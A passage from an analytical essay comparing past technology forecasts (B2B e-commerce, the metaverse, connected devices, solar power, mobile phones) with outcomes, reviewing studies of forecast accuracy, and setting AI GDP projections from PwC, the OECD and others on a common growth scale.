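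These surveys do not report sales through marketplaces, but the wholesalers' figures put a rough upper limit on them. Merchant wholesalers sold about $68 billion electronically without EDI, or 15% of their electronic sales, and that total includes sales through marketplaces, their own websites and any other channel. Forrester had expected marketplaces alone to take more than half. Electronic markets that the survey left out cannot make up the difference. Together with agents and brokers, they handled about a tenth of all wholesale trade, on the order of $530 billion a year, and much of that trade did not involve the internet.

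The executives Forrester interviewed may well have been sincere about their plans. Kafka, the Forrester analyst quoted in the announcement, added that most firms were "still not exactly sure how they'll participate". Firms could plan to join a marketplace without yet paying to replace an ordering system that already worked, which is expensive for the company and for every supplier connected to it.

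### Gartner's $7.29 trillion

Forrester's competitor GartnerGroup, now Gartner, made a larger forecast in February 2000. It expected worldwide B2B e-commerce to grow from $145 billion in 1999 to $7.29 trillion in 2004, as reported in Datamation's *New reports* (2000). That is a fiftyfold increase, which would require sales to more than double every year for five years. Gartner expected companies that set up online marketplaces to handle $2.71 trillion, or 37%, of the 2004 total.

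Estimates of online trade could vary widely depending on what they counted. The first official count put American manufacturers' online orders at $485 billion in 1999, according to the U.S. Embassy in Tokyo's *Census Bureau Surveys Online Business*. That was more than three times the worldwide sales Gartner estimated for the same year, the starting point of its forecast. Both figures could be right, because the Census Bureau included orders over private networks and Gartner did not. An executive who compared the official figure with Gartner's forecast might easily have concluded that online trade was growing faster than predicted, when many of the orders in the official count went through networks that predated the boom.

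Early in 2001, as the American economy slowed, Gartner revised its forecast. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported the new figures as $919 billion for 2001, $1.9 trillion for 2002, $3.6 trillion for 2003, $6 trillion for 2004 and $8.5 trillion for 2005. The 2004 figure was 18% lower than before, while the 2001 figure was only slightly below the earlier $953 billion reported in E-Commerce Times' *B2B in 2000 Blossoms to $433B*. Gartner reasoned that a weak economy would reduce total sales but also push companies towards cheaper ways of buying.

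Gartner had noticed the main obstacle by then. Its research director, Lauren Shu, said the move to the internet would be slower than expected because private EDI systems had served companies well and were deeply embedded in many industries. That was correct, and it mattered because the forecast excluded private networks. Gartner still projected that online trade would grow almost fourteenfold between 2000 and 2004.

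The closest available check on Gartner's forecast is its North American portion, which InternetNews' *B2B Outlook in 2004* gives as $2.84 trillion of the $7.29 trillion total. The official US total was $1.82 trillion with EDI and perhaps $0.27 trillion without it. Adding Canada's trade would not come close to making up the difference on Gartner's definition. Gartner therefore missed by about as much as Forrester did, at least in this region.

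Other firms' forecasts varied widely. MediaPost's *B2B Better Than Not 2B* (2001) listed predictions for worldwide e-commerce in 2004 that ranged from $963 billion to $4 trillion, and Gartner's was higher still. The forecasts differed partly because firms defined e-commerce differently. Gartner counted goods again each time a company resold them, which produces a much larger total than counting only the value each company adds.

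Differences in definition do not explain every error, though. The Boston Consulting Group predicted that American B2B e-commerce would rise from $1.2 trillion to $4.8 trillion by 2004, according to InternetNews' *B2B E-commerce Seen Growing*. Its starting figure was nearly three times Gartner's estimate for the whole world in 2000, so it almost certainly included EDI. The forecast should therefore be compared with the full $1.82 trillion, and it was still more than two and a half times that amount.

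### Late, or wrong?

Electronic trade kept growing after 2004. According to the Census Bureau, American manufacturers' electronic sales reached $1.27 trillion in 2005 and $1.86 trillion in 2007. If wholesalers' electronic sales just stayed at their 2004 level, total B2B sales exceeded or came very close to $2.7 trillion in 2007, three years later than Forrester had projected. By 2018, manufacturers alone sold nearly $4.0 trillion electronically, two thirds of everything they shipped, according to an AutoInformed report on later Census figures.

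Forrester's forecast was about three years early on the broad definition. The delay was longer on Forrester's own definition, because wholesalers still relied overwhelmingly on private EDI in 2007. Even three years mattered to anyone who acted on the forecast. A company that built a marketplace in 2000 for the trade expected in 2004 had to survive until that trade arrived, and much of it then went through other channels.

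McKinsey's revision for connected devices also amounts to a delay, if the revised figures are right. They rise to between $5.5 trillion and $12.6 trillion in 2030. If growth is steady between 2025 and 2030, the low scenario would reach its original 2025 figure in about 2027, and the high scenario in about 2029. Unlike the growth in electronic trade, this later growth is a projection that nobody has yet checked.

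In all three cases organisations changed more slowly than the forecasters expected, even where the technology worked. Factories stayed in the pilot phase, hospitals and public agencies captured little of the value McKinsey saw in their data, and wholesalers kept their EDI. Uses that needed less reorganisation did better. Households bought robot vacuum cleaners, and location services captured more of their potential than any other sector in the big data study. Online retail fits the pattern too, as American retailers' online sales grew by 26% a year between 2000 and 2004, compared with 7.5% for manufacturers' electronic sales. But retailers' online sales started from a tiny base and were still only 2% of all retail sales in 2004. The pace of adoption matters for the AI figures because it was also the assumption that changed PwC's result the most.

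The three cases should not carry equal weight as evidence. Forrester and Gartner forecast the amount of online trade for a specific year, and an agency with no stake in the forecasts later measured a similar quantity. McKinsey also named a year for connected devices, but only McKinsey has estimated the result. The big data projection was checked before its potential was due to be realized. The online trade forecasts could be off by as much as a factor of ten, compared with roughly a factor of two for connected devices by McKinsey's own estimate. This one comparison can't show that outside checks find larger errors, and the gap may reflect the dot-com boom.

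McKinsey and Gartner also both lowered their forecasts for a given year while publishing a larger figure for a later one, which hid the cut from anyone who read only the headlines. Gartner lowered its forecast for 2004 from $7.29 trillion to $6 trillion, but its new headline figure was $8.5 trillion, for 2005. McKinsey lowered its top estimate for 2025 from $11.1 trillion to $6.3 trillion, but the press reported its $12.6 trillion figure for 2030.

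## Which technologies were greatly overestimated, and which underestimated?

Forecasters have overestimated some new technologies and underestimated others. Connected devices, big data and online trade between companies all fell short of their projections. But Forrester, whose $2.7 trillion forecast for online trade was too high, had earlier published a forecast for online shopping that was too low. Anyone who wants to correct the AI figures for past errors therefore has to decide which earlier technologies AI resembles.

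### The metaverse

The metaverse is a shared three-dimensional virtual world in which people meet, work and shop as animated figures. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021 to pursue the idea. In March 2022, Citi's *Metaverse and Money* (2022) put the total addressable market at $8 trillion to $13 trillion by 2030, with about five billion users. In June, McKinsey (2022) said the metaverse had "the potential to grow up to $5 trillion in value by 2030". That estimate included $2.6 trillion from e-commerce and $125 billion from games. Eric Sheridan, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, called the metaverse an "$8 trillion market opportunity", according to Fortune (2022).

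A table in Citi's later report, *Life, the Metaverse and Everything* (2022), shows how little evidence is needed to produce such a figure. It multiplies world GDP in 2030, put at $127.9 trillion, by the digital economy's share of GDP and the metaverse's share of the digital economy. The result is $1.9 trillion if those shares are 15% and 10%, and $19.2 trillion if they are 30% and 50%. Citi had an outside estimate for the digital economy's share, which was 24.3% in 2025, but for the metaverse's share it just tried values from 10% to 50%. If the digital economy is a quarter of GDP, Citi's estimate of $8 trillion to $13 trillion for the metaverse requires a share between 25% and 40%, and the table contains no evidence that 25% is more likely than 10% or 1%.

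McKinsey's *Value creation in the metaverse* (2022), a slide deck for an International Monetary Fund forum, offers more evidence, though it isn't strong. It counts about $120 billion of metaverse investment in 2022, but $90 billion to $100 billion of this was mergers and acquisitions, which change who owns a company without building anything new. Venture capital and private equity supplied only $5 billion to $10 billion. McKinsey also reports that a quarter of executives expected the metaverse to bring in more than 15% of corporate revenue within five years. The executives Forrester interviewed in 2000 were just as keen on online marketplaces.

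The 2030 deadline is four years away, so these projections haven't failed yet. The best public evidence of progress comes from Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes virtual-reality headsets, smart glasses and the software for them. Meta (2026) reported that the division took in $2.2 billion in 2025, 3% more than the year before, and lost $19.2 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue fell 6% to $443 million because Meta sold fewer headsets, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026).

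Meta has also cut back. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) reports that Meta cut hundreds of jobs in the division and put Horizon Worlds, its main virtual-reality app, into maintenance mode. By the middle of 2026 the division had lost about $88 billion since late 2020, and it lost another $4.1 billion in the third quarter. *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that Meta expects the division to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. Some of the losses came from spending on smart glasses, which have sold better than headsets and mostly don't put users in a virtual world. In October 2026 Meta (2026) told investors that Reality Labs, too, was now focused on "personal superintelligence", its name for a very capable AI assistant.

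Headset shipments are falling across the industry. According to TechChannel News' *XR headwear shipments to dip 12% in 2026*, the research firm Omdia expects shipments of standalone headsets to fall by 15% in 2026, to 4.7 million, and to fall again in 2027. That would be the fifth yearly decline in a row. The wider market for wearable displays and smart glasses grew by 44.4% in 2025, but Ubrani and Llamas (2026), in *XR Market Grew 44.4% in 2025 as Smart Glasses Redefine the Category*, attributed this mainly to smart glasses and found that headset shipments had dropped sharply.

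Even forecasts for the following year missed the decline. IDC had predicted that headset shipments would grow by 87% in 2026 and pass their 2021 peak of 11.2 million, according to TelecomLead's *AR/VR headset market faces 2025 decline before strong rebound in 2026*. Partway through 2026, IDC's *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools* (2026) put the year's growth at 9.5%, with mixed-reality headsets, which overlay virtual objects on a view of the real room, down 27.2%. The two forecasts may not cover exactly the same devices, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

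The metaverse is far behind the pace needed to reach $5 trillion in 2030. Even if the whole metaverse was worth a hundred times the revenue of Meta's Reality Labs in 2025, or about $220 billion, it would have to grow by 87% a year for five years. Revenue at Reality Labs has been roughly flat. A hundred times is probably generous, since Meta made about 80% of the headsets McKinsey counted in 2022.

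The projections could still technically come true, because forecasters can choose in 2030 what to count as the metaverse. Citi counted activity on phones, computers and games consoles as well as headsets. It needed a definition that broad to reach five billion users, well above the 3.64 billion people who now use Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Meta's other apps each day. McKinsey's gaming figure could be right without anyone buying a headset, because people already spend more than $125 billion a year on video games.

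### Fifty billion devices and a million robotaxis

Other forecasts have reached their target dates and proved too high. Around 2010, technology companies began predicting 50 billion connected devices by 2020. The best-known forecast came in 2011 from Cisco, which makes networking equipment. According to Connected World's *Did the Predictions Come True?*, the number in 2022 was closer to 13 or 14 billion, depending on who counted and how.

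That comparison is a little unfair to Cisco, because its total included phones and computers, which most recent counts of connected devices leave out. The research firm IoT Analytics estimated that there were 21.7 billion connected devices at the end of 2020, of which 11.7 billion were not phones, computers or similar equipment. Cisco's forecast was therefore about 2.3 times the estimated total on its own definition and 4.3 times the total on the narrower one. No statistical agency counts these devices, so both estimates come from a firm that sells research on the industry.

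Cisco's forecast of 50 billion connected devices by 2020 required growth of only 15% a year from 12.5 billion in 2010. The number grew by roughly 6% a year. IDC made a similar mistake over a much shorter period. At the end of 2015, it predicted 22 billion connected devices by 2018, well above even Connected World's count for 2022.

Forecasts for driverless cars missed by more. In April 2019 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, predicted that the company would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla had none that year, and when it opened a small service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee rode in each car. By then Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, so the technology was late rather than impossible. Musk was promoting his own product, and his prediction was closer to a promise than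 a consultancy's projection. But he gave a number and a year, which makes his prediction easier to check than Citi's metaverse projections.

### Forecasts that were far too low

In 1995 the research firm Jupiter Communications projected that American consumers would spend $3.1 billion a year online by 1998. Forrester forecast $2.3 billion. According to the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, an archive of early claims about the internet, the actual figure was more than $13 billion. That is over four times Jupiter's forecast and almost six times Forrester's.

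The $13 billion figure comes from a 1999 magazine article by Evan Schwartz on the five worst predictions about the internet, and it probably includes travel, tickets and share dealing. The Census Bureau, which does not class those as retail, later put 1998 online retail sales at about $5 billion, only 1.6 times Jupiter's forecast. Both firms underestimated online shopping by either figure, but the size of their error depends on what they meant to include, as it did with Forrester's later forecast of trade between companies.

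The clearest underestimates were of solar power. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes long-range scenarios in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*. The central scenario in the 2010 edition put the world's solar capacity at about 180 gigawatts in 2024. The world reached that level around the beginning of 2015, nine years early, and had more than ten times as much by the end of 2024.

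The IEA repeated this miss in edition after edition, so it was probably not bad luck. It kept raising its starting point to match what had been built and then projecting that yearly installations would stay roughly level, but they kept climbing. The IEA has replied that these were scenarios based on the policies governments had adopted or announced, not forecasts. That is fair, and consultancies can say the same about their own figures. But governments kept adding policies and panels kept getting cheaper, so a scenario that held policy still was a poor guide to the future.

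Solar power also shows how an underestimate can reinforce itself. Manufacturers learn to make panels more cheaply as they make more of them, and lower prices attract more buyers. A forecaster who assumes slow sales will therefore expect high prices, which then seem to justify the sales forecast. Panel prices fell by roughly 90% during the 2010s.

The most famous underestimate is also the least well documented. According to WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, McKinsey told AT&T in 1980 that the United States would have 900,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000. The actual number was 109 million, about 120 times as many. In 1999, *The Economist* dated the study to the early 1980s and said the 900,000 was for the whole world. The world had more than 700 million subscribers by 2000, about 800 times the forecast. Others attribute the number to AT&T itself. Neither WatersTechnology nor *The Economist*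 cites the original study, so the story is best treated as an anecdote.

The McKinsey anecdote is at least plausible. In *The Economist*'s version, McKinsey objected that the handsets were heavy, the batteries ran down, coverage was patchy and calls were expensive. All of this was true in the early 1980s. McKinsey's mistake, if it made one, was to assume that mobile phones would still have these problems in 2000.

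### What separates the two groups?

Four factors might explain why some technologies were overestimated and others underestimated: whether the product kept getting cheaper, whether it was useful before other companies changed how they worked, whether regulation or government policy strongly affected it, and whether it was clear what to count. The entries below are judgements made with hindsight.

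| Technology | Forecast compared with outcome | Got much cheaper | Useful before others changed | Policy mattered greatly | Clear what to count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaverse | Far too high on the current path | No | No | No | No |
| Connected devices | 2 to 4 times too high | Yes | Often not | No | No |
| Robotaxis | A million forecast, none in 2020 | Not by 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Online shopping | 2 to 4 times too low (Jupiter) | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
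| Solar power | 10 times too low | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mobile phones | Perhaps 120 times too low | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Regulation explains the least about why some technologies were overestimated and others underestimated. Robotaxis needed permission to operate, but so did mobile networks, which need licences to use the airwaves. Solar power depended heavily on government subsidies. Policy can speed a technology up as well as hold it back, and forecasters can misjudge its effect in either direction.

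Falling costs are a better explanation, provided they include the cost of everything the buyer has to do. All three underestimated products became much cheaper, but so did the sensors in connected devices. The total cost of adopting solar panels and phones fell along with their price, whereas sensors are a small part of what a factory spends on a project that also involves new software, staff training and a different way of running the production line.

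This makes it hard to separate cost from dependence on other companies. A new mobile phone could immediately call any landline, a solar panel fed an existing grid, and an online bookshop could use the postal service and its customers' credit cards. A virtual shopping street is worth little until both shops and shoppers use it, and Forrester's online marketplaces had the same problem with buyers and suppliers. Robotaxis are the exception, because they could use ordinary roads and serve ordinary passengers, but the cars weren't yet good enough to drive themselves.

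The metaverse and connected devices were both vaguely defined and overestimated, though the vagueness may reflect how they were forecast more than the technologies themselves. Analysts who can choose what belongs to the metaverse can raise the total by including a large part of all e-commerce. They could not do this with solar forecasts measured in gigawatts of panels.

AI shares features with both the underestimated and the overestimated technologies. An employee can use a chatbot without waiting for anyone else to change, the price of a given level of ability has been falling, and AI companies' revenue has already passed some forecasts. But the larger savings in the trillion-dollar projections require companies to reorganise their work, as connected factories did, and the term "AI" is loose enough to cover almost any software.

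These patterns are only suggestions, because six cases are far too few to establish them. If a coin toss decided whether each technology had a given feature in the table, that feature would still have a 1 in 32 chance of perfectly separating the three overestimates from the three underestimates. With four features, the chance that at least one does so is about 1 in 8, and an analyst who tried twenty would find at least one almost half the time. The actual features were not assigned at random, but people who already know which technologies succeeded can easily find a reason for it.

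The timing of the forecasts may also explain some of the errors. Forrester underestimated online shopping in 1995, when few people shopped online, and overestimated online trade between companies in 2000, at the top of the dot-com boom. Citi and McKinsey published their metaverse figures in 2022, a few months after interest had surged. Perhaps forecasters mostly project the mood of the time. The IEA doesn't fit this explanation well, because it kept underestimating solar power through years of rapid growth and great enthusiasm.

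The two groups also contain different kinds of forecast. The underestimates are forecasts of sales, subscribers and gigawatts. None estimates a technology's value to the whole economy, as McKinsey's metaverse figure and PwC's $15.7 trillion for AI do. Mobile phones and solar power show that people can adopt a technology much faster than experts expect, but not that consultancies ever underestimate total value. Such an underestimate would be hard to spot, since no agency measures that value.

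Famous mistakes also don't show how common large errors are. Schwartz was looking for the worst internet predictions when he picked Jupiter's, and people still repeat the mobile phone story because the number is absurd. Hardly anyone remembers a forecast that was 20% too high, or an analyst who correctly predicted that a product would fail. To find out how often forecasters make large errors, and in which direction, researchers have to collect forecasts before looking at how they turned out.

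## How accurate are technology forecasts in general, and why do they miss?

A few research teams have collected forecasts and then graded them. For forecasts more than ten years ahead, they report success rates from 14% to 76%. Much of this variation probably comes from differences in what the teams asked and how strictly they graded.

### From 14% to 76%

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, graded about 300 forecasts of when particular events would happen. Kott and Perconti (2018) summarise the grading rule and the results in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the stated year, so an event forecast in 2000 for 2010 had to happen between 2007 and 2013. About 38% to 39% of forecasts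 up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with only 14% of those for eleven years or more, even though the longer forecasts had a wider window.

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and counted it as correct if its average rating was "Okay" or better. About 45% were correct, according to Muehlhauser (2016) in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. The rate was about 80% in computing and communications, and 50% or less in every other field. The experts gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and business computing, and some of their worst to human hibernation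 and digging with nuclear explosives.

Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, found much higher accuracy. They took 81 forecasts of ground-warfare technology, nearly all for 2020, from five sets of 1990s writings, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists assessed the forecasts. A technology counted as achieved if someone in any technologically developed country had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale or used it, even experimentally. Forecasts could earn partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. Forecasts about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles.

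Fye and colleagues counted an event that happened much earlier than forecast as a miss, while Kott and Perconti gave credit for anything that existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues also dropped forecasts for more than 20 years ahead as outliers, so the periods the two studies cover barely overlap. Neither the 14% nor the 76% figure accounts for important technologies that nobody forecast, a gap Kott and Perconti acknowledge.

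All three studies found that forecasts about computing did better than most others. Albright attributes this to computers already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. That is mildly encouraging for forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but it is weak evidence about forecasts of AI's economic value.

### The same forecasts, graded twice

A forecaster's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how the predictions are graded. Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, has credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy. The software engineer Dan Luu graded the list of predictions Diamandis had cited and found 7% accuracy. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu counted a prediction as correct only if it was true as written. None of the well-known futurists he could score this way did better than 10%.

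Loose wording makes the higher score possible. In 2005, Kurzweil told audiences that computers would disappear by 2010. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* points out that if this only meant phones and other small devices would replace computers, it had already happened when he said it.

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky reached a more favorable conclusion about a different group. He asked the research firm Arb Research to grade predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their stories and not for being right. With ambiguous cases and near misses excluded, Asimov was right 44% of the time, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. Luu objects that near misses should count as misses, and that Arb marked as correct some statements that were hardly predictions, such as a claim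 that something "may well" happen.

Two other sets of forecasts have both a stricter and a more lenient grade. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own one-year forecasts with or without half credit for partial successes. For the more lenient grade, Kott and Perconti counted how many of their 81 forecasts pointed to a line of research that had advanced and was still active, whether or not the predicted system existed. The stricter figures for the three writers in this table count every ambiguous forecast as wrong.

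| Forecasts | Stricter grading | More lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 7% | 86% |
| Asimov | 35% | 44% |
| Clarke | 40% | 47% |
| Heinlein | 28% | 32% |
| State of AI Report | 48% | 57% |
| Kott and Perconti's military forecasts | 76% | 89% |

Except for Kurzweil, the choice of grading changes the result by less than 15 percentage points. That is far too little to turn 14% into 76%, so much of the remaining difference must come from what the forecasts were about and whether the date mattered. For the same reason, near misses can't be the main reason Luu's scores are so much lower than Karnofsky's. Luu accepts that the three writers would still do significantly better than the futurists under stricter grading.

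Luu and Karnofsky also disagree about what counts as a good record. Karnofsky thinks that getting about half of non-obvious predictions right is respectable, and that today's forecasters, who put in more work, deserve at least that much trust. But hit rates are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Anyone can score well by forecasting that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years, as Muehlhauser (2019) notes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*. On the predictions Arb rated as difficult, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, while Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. To judge whether 45% is good, we would need to know what a simple method, such as extending the current trend, would have scored on the same questions.

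A second problem is that forecasters rarely say how confident they are. Kahn and Wiener came close, writing that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the claims on their list. Only about 45% came true, so Muehlhauser considers them hugely overconfident. Karnofsky agrees that past forecasters were overconfident but doesn't think this makes their predictions worthless. His view is reasonable for someone looking for ideas about the future. But a company that invests because of a figure tied to a date needs that figure to be roughly right as published, so Luu's standard is better for headline projections.

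All these percentages leave out forecasts that nobody could check. A 1964 forecast, for example, put "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but didn't define "reliable". In a 2012 extension of Fye and colleagues' project, analysts could check only 1,055 of the 2,279 forecasts they extracted, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Documenting that something happened is usually easier than documenting that it didn't, so the missing forecasts may well have failed more often than the ones counted.

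### Are longer forecasts always worse?

The drop from 38% to 14% in Fye and colleagues' study suggests that forecasts become much less reliable after ten years, but later evidence is less clear. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same 30% rule to 423 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasts covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology, and were all for at least ten years ahead. Those for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than those for ten.

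In a large study of political and economic forecasts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that accuracy fell only slightly when experts looked a few years further ahead. In the figures that Open Philanthropy quotes, experts' stated probabilities typically differed from how often the events happened by about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead, and by about 16 for those that mostly looked three to five years ahead. Experts were also about a fifth worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones in the longer-range forecasts.

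Long-range forecasts may be accurate in some samples because forecasters choose easier questions when they look further ahead. For example, population forecasts can be fairly accurate over 20 years because most of the people who will be adults by then are already alive. Open Philanthropy, which makes grants and forecasts their results, found no clear relationship between accuracy and time horizon in its own predictions, but added that this might be true only of the questions it had chosen. The spread of AI through the world economy is harder to forecast, so Fye and colleagues' 14% is probably a better guide than Mullins's result to forecasts like PwC's, made in 2017 for 13 years ahead.

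### From dates to dollars

Most of these studies grade whether and when something happened, not how much money it was worth, so a forecast can pass and still be a poor guide to value. Suppose an analyst expects a market to reach $100 billion in ten years while growing at 25% a year. Sales in the target year would be only about $51 billion if the market develops three years late, and about $195 billion if it develops three years early. Under Fye and colleagues' rule, the forecast would count as correct in both cases.

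Kott and Perconti's test is even further from measuring economic value. They recommend grading forecasts on whether a technology is ready, not whether people have adopted it, because adoption also depends on markets and competition. That makes sense for planning military research, but a headline projection is right only if the technology works, companies adopt it on schedule and each use is worth what the analyst assumed. If the chances of these were 76%, 50% and 50%, each assuming the earlier conditions were met, 19% of projections would be right. The two 50% figures are invented, but any realistic figures would give a result below 76%.

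Mullins came closest to testing economic projections, and found that economic forecasts were the least accurate of all. This is weak evidence, because the 30% rule suits events better than quantities. For example, a 1978 report forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close. Mullins marked the forecast as wrong because employment had already reached 55% in 1985, slightly too early to count as correct under the rule. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the study, advised against drawing major conclusions from it.

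The accuracy studies give good reason to doubt a precise value projected for a distant year, but they can't show how far off a typical trillion-dollar projection is, or even whether such projections are usually too high.

### Why forecasts miss

Connected devices, big data and online trade all fell short of forecasts partly because organisations changed slowly. The consultancy Arthur D. Little similarly blames errors in technology forecasts on a focus on technology and economics that leaves out social, political and behavioural factors. Fye and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. They found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while methods based on data were best at predicting when, as one would expect if technologies work but spread at an unexpected pace. But if slow organisations were the main problem, events would mostly happen later than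 forecast, and Fye and colleagues found that they came early about as often as late.

Mullins found the same balance, perhaps partly because of how she measured errors. She defined the timing error as the gap between the forecast date and the date the event happened. An event that has not happened has no such date, so the most premature forecasts may be missing from the comparison.

Luu puts more of the blame on how forecasters reason. Many of the futurists knew little about the subjects they discussed and applied one big idea, often exponential growth, to everything. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year annually within ten years. According to Luu, the actual annual increase was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Small errors in a growth rate also compound. A market that grows by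 25% a year reaches about nine times its original size after ten years, while one that grows by 35% reaches about twenty times.

Forecasters can predict a trend correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The futurist Patrick Dixon foresaw that phone lines would get cheaper and expected homes to have many of them, but people bought mobile phones instead. Anyone who projects the value of AI from the falling price of computing could make the same kind of mistake.

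Even if forecasters are unbiased, the press can make the figures the public sees less accurate. Suppose ten firms estimate the value of a technology, and each has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of two of the truth, with errors equally likely in either direction. If newspapers report only the largest estimate, readers will typically see a figure nearly three times too high. This assumes the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Some journalists did pick the top of McKinsey's range for connected devices.

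Clients also prefer a single forecast to a range. Hines (2009), in *How accurate are your forecasts*, recalls a three-year project on science and technology in 2025, sponsored by 18 large organisations. The clients understood why forecasters give a range, but still insisted that his team take its "best shot".

Firms that publish forecasts often have something to sell. The sociologists Neil Pollock and Robin Williams call research firms such as Gartner "promissory organisations" because their business is producing expectations about technology. According to New Space Economy, companies also use market forecasts to raise money, and consultants use them to frame demand. These motives are real, but it is harder to show that they make forecasts less accurate. Fye and colleagues tested nine features of each forecast, including the type of publication it came from, and found that only the forecasting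 method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. This is some evidence that commercial motives don't have a large effect, though publication type is a crude measure of who stands to gain. A motive to exaggerate would also probably affect a dollar figure more than a date.

The lack of any penalty for being wrong may matter more. Muehlhauser found no sign that anyone connected with even the best-known long-range studies had gone back to check them. The blog post *Disappointment in the Future* (2009) argues that a television station has no reason to show viewers what its guest predicted three years ago. Luu points out that a futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right still has 20 successes to advertise.

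Some forecasters reply that accuracy is the wrong test. Vanston, in *Better forecasts*, argues that a forecast is valuable if it leads to better decisions, and that the best ones often don't come true because people act to prevent what they predict. Vanston chairs a forecasting company, but the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) also states that a successful forecast need not be accurate. This argument is a good defence of warnings, but it works less well for an estimate of how many trillions AI will add, because a company that relies on a figure three times too high will probably invest too much.

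### Firms that grade themselves

Some firms also publish candid reviews of their own forecasts. McKinsey cut its estimates for connected devices, Hines reviewed his own firm's predictions, and the State of AI Report lists 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses since 2018. In 2023 the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single AI model. A year later it marked this as a miss, and it kept that grade after the prediction came true.

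These reviews show that a firm with a commercial interest in forecasting can still admit its mistakes. But firms decide for themselves whether to publish a review, and those with poor records have less reason to do so. Forecasters can also badly misjudge their own records. *Assessing Kurzweil*, which used volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, concluded that he was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". McKinsey was much harder on itself, but its review was not independent.

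## How do the AI projections compare with economists' estimates and results so far?

PwC's $15.7 trillion projection is for 2030, but it can already be checked against economists' estimates of what AI will add to growth and against official statistics for the nearly four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### One scale for all the estimates

PwC reported a level effect, while most economists report a growth effect. To convert one into the other, find the yearly rate that compounds to 14% over fourteen years:

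1.14^(1/14) − 1 ≈ 0.0094

PwC's figure therefore amounts to about 0.9 percentage points of extra growth a year.

Many economists estimate growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour or capital doesn't explain. When AI raises TFP, investment becomes more profitable, so firms add equipment and output per hour rises by more than TFP. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. The second range is about one and a half times the first, so the table below multiplies TFP estimates by 1.5 to approximate the gain in labour productivity growth. If hours worked stay the same, this is also the extra growth in GDP.

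Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low estimate in 2024, calculating that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) put other numbers into the same formula and got 0.68 points. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that AI would make US GDP 1.5% higher by 2035.

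The OECD has also published a wider range of 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth in countries with high exposure to AI, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026 the World Trade Organization (WTO) put the gain from AI at 13.2% of world GDP by 2040, according to *WTO：预计到2040年AI推动全球GDP增长13.2%* (冯, 2026). Economists at the bank BNP Paribas describe two global scenarios that are more cautious.

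| Estimate | Published figure | Place and period | Extra growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points of TFP growth | US, ten years | 0.1 |
| BNP Paribas, two scenarios | GDP 1.3% or 4% higher | World, ten years | 0.1 or 0.4 |
| Arnon | GDP 1.5% higher | US, by 2035 | 0.15 |
| OECD | 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth | Highly exposed countries, ten years | 0.4 to 1.3 |
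| Goldman Sachs (2023) | GDP 7% higher | World, ten years | 0.7 |
| WTO | GDP 13.2% higher | World, by 2040 | 0.8 |
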